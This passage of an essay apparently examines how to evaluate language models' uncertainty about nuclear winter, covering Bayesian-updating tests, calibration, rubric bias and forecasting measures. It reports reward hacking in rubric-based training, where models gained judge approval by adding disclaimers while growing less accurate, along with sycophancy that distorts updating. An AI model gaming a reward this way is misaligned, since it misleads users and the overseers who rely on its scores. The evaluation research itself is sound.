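Graders can show the model a real finding published after its training, such as a new simulation of smoke and rain. In a separate conversation, they give it a claim of the same length that points the same way but has no evidence behind it. They then compare how much each one changes the model's log-odds. A good model's log-odds change clearly after the finding and hardly at all after the claim.

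Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, measured such changes in biology, where the answers are known. Each question states a hypothesis, such as that a certain drug makes a gene less active in a type of cancer cell. The model sees up to 16 related experimental results and, as they accumulate, states how likely the hypothesis is to be true. Igoe and colleagues then calculated a slope that compares the size of the model's updates with what the outcomes justify. A slope of 1 means the updates are the right size on average. A slope of 0.5 means that when the model multiplies the odds by four, it should on average have multiplied them by two.

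Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave a true hypothesis a higher probability than a false one about three-quarters of the time. But their probabilities were generally too low, and they scored no better overall than a forecaster who always answers 50 per cent. Models also tended to overreact to individual results, and their answers depended on the order in which the results appeared.

Nobody can calculate this slope for nuclear winter, because it requires known outcomes, but the order test still works. A model should reach the same credence whether it reads a fuel survey before or after a smoke simulation. Pasting in the same study twice should have no more effect than pasting it in once.

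Graders can also check whether a model updates consistently with its own probabilities, as Atwell and colleagues do. Suppose a model gives the 400-warhead claim a probability of 60 per cent, and gives a certain simulation result a 20 per cent chance of appearing if the claim is true and an 80 per cent chance if it is false. The ratio is 0.25, as in the earlier example, so the result should lower the model's credence to 27 per cent. If the model answers 45 per cent, it has moved less than half as far as it should.

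This check doesn't require knowing the correct answer, but a model with absurd figures can pass it as long as the figures are consistent with each other. Atwell and colleagues also found that sycophancy can make a model that normally updates too little look more consistent, because it happens to make the model update more.

The alternative is to let experts decide how far the answer should move. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) does this for medical diagnosis with a scale from 1 to 5. A model that substantially overreacts gets 2, and one that revises in proportion to the evidence, without counting related findings twice, gets 5. Scientists at Rutgers and Los Alamos would probably disagree about what is proportionate for soot. When Lorenz and Fritz gave a GPT-5.1 panel newer measurements of the ice sheets, its median estimates fell by 11 to 28 per cent.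 They avoided the problem by making no claim about whether that was the right amount.

### Calibration on questions that resolve

This test needs questions that observation can settle about parts of the chain. Besides the height of wildfire smoke, graders could ask how long particles from a volcanic eruption will stay in the stratosphere, or whether a government will ban grain exports after a bad harvest. They would then measure coverage and the interval score. On FermiEval's estimation questions, for example, models' ranges were far too narrow.

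The weakness is that wildfires differ from burning cities. Lorenz and Fritz saw a similar problem even within one set of security tasks, where the largest error came when the hidden agent had outperformed every agent the panel had seen.

Igoe and colleagues trained a model on two areas of biology and tested it on a third. Its calibration carried over, but its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones did not. If the same holds for soot, a model that does well on wildfires may express the right amount of uncertainty about a burning city without being able to tell which research group is right. It would still be useful, because a user could trust the width of the range it gives.

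Some researchers have tried to score forecasts that never resolve. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) describes the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents expected. If 40 per cent of fire scientists say that rain would remove most of the soot, but the group expected only 25 per cent to say so, that answer scores well. The method gives respondents a reason to answer honestly, but they could all still be wrong.

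A tournament on existential risks used a related measure: how well forecasters predicted one another's views. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the best predictors gave lower probabilities of catastrophe from every source. This is only indirect evidence that the risks are low. The same result from language models would be even weaker evidence, because models with similar training could predict one another well and share the same mistake.

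### Who writes the marking guide

All four tests require judgement, the first most of all. If scientists from the Rutgers group wrote the rubric, they might give a point for stating that a regional war would cool the whole planet, while scientists from Los Alamos might give one for stating that it probably wouldn't. Both groups would be marking in good faith, but a model trained on either rubric would learn to take a side.

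Agreement among graders wouldn't reveal the bias, because they can agree closely by following the same biased rubric. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) found that the average correlation between model graders was about 0.24 when each devised its own criteria and about 0.62 when they shared a rubric's structure. By this measure, about 62 per cent of their agreement came from the rubric.

A fairer method would have each research group write its own rubric. Graders would score every answer with both rubrics and publish the difference between the two scores. The main score would use only the criteria that both groups accept, such as stating that the Los Alamos result is for a war with 100 small bombs. The groups could probably agree on most criteria, since they dispute only some of the steps. The remaining criteria would show which side an answer favours.

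It also helps to grade some answers without a rubric, to see how much the rubric changes the grades. *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (2026) compared models' ratings of political positions with and without written definitions. Most ratings changed little when definitions were added, but 19 per cent moved by three points or more. This comparison doesn't show whether the definitions made the ratings more accurate.

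Concrete criteria are probably more reliable than general ones. In *Autorubric* (2026), the disagreement rate was 27.9 per cent for criteria that required critical analysis, compared with 21.5 per cent overall. "Gives both soot estimates" is therefore a better criterion than "weighs the evidence fairly", even though the second is closer to what users need.

### Would training on it teach stock hedging?

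Some existing measures would give a model credit for saying very little. *Unfolding the Interdisciplinary Complexities of Climate Science* (2026) scores how answers handle uncertainty from 0 to 2, and mentioning it in passing earns 1. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) looks for overconfidence by flagging answers that use no hedging words on disputed topics. "Experts disagree, and much remains uncertain" would get a point from the first and pass the second. Both are tools for measuring models, and the problem would become much worse if a developer used them as training rewards.

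Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on rubrics for medicine and science. In the rubrics they analysed, 90.2 per cent of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, whether a fact, a format or a disclaimer. In one medical run, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions, while the same kind of judges without the rubric preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers became 1.07 points more complete, but 0.85 points less accurate and 2.91 points less concise.

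Mahmoud and colleagues did not study disputed science, so the claim that this kind of training would teach formulaic hedging about nuclear winter is an inference. The inference is strong, because a disclaimer is one of the easiest things for a model to add to an answer.

Part of the problem is that rubrics usually add up points. Suppose naming the disputed step with both soot estimates is worth 4 points, and acknowledging uncertainty, mentioning both groups and calling for more research are worth 2 each. An answer that says only "Rutgers and Los Alamos disagree, the matter is uncertain and more research is needed" gets 6 out of 10. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) considers an alternative in which some criteria earn points only if an answer meets all of them. If the first three criteria were linked this way, the same answer would get only the 2 points for calling for more research.

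Grouping works only if the grader checks every part. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, about a third of the wrongly awarded credits went to answers that met one part of a criterion but missed another. A safer method would be to have the grader mark each part separately and ordinary software combine the marks.

A rubric should also penalize unwarranted hedging. If the test includes questions with firm answers, such as whether soot absorbs sunlight, a model that hedges everything will lose points on them. Developers should keep some of the symmetry and evidence questions out of training so that a model can't pass them by rote.

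### Direct tests on nuclear winter

No formal test of how language models answer questions about nuclear winter appears to have been published. *NuclearQAv2* (2026) sounds related but covers nuclear science and engineering. A better-known study by Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested whether models would use nuclear weapons in simulated crises, but not what they tell people about the effects (Axios, *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026).

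There is one informal test, Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate*. It asked six models whether a third world war would most likely cause a severe nuclear winter (about 10 °C of cooling), a "nuclear autumn" (a few degrees), or no cooling. At first, four chose winter, while Grok 4.3 and Perplexity Sonar Pro chose autumn. After reading one another's arguments, all six chose winter.

The unanimous vote is much less informative than it looks. Claude Opus 4.8 argued that even 2 to 5 °C of global cooling would count as a nuclear winter because of the harm it would do, although the question classed cooling of a few degrees as nuclear autumn. Two models could therefore predict the same cooling and vote differently. GPT-5.5 gave the severity of the worst outcome as one reason for its vote, but the question was about which outcome was more likely. We also can't tell from a single run whether Grok and Perplexity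 changed their votes because of the arguments or because they were outnumbered.

Forced choices can also distort the probabilities that models report. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*, six models chose the chance of total human annihilation within 100 years from 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent. Four chose 25 and two chose 0. GPT-5.4 rejected 0 as not credible and 50 as too pessimistic, which left only 25. A model whose estimate was 3 per cent would have had no accurate option. Both exercises would have been more useful if the models had been asked for their own numerical estimates, and the debate should also have included questions about several specific wars.
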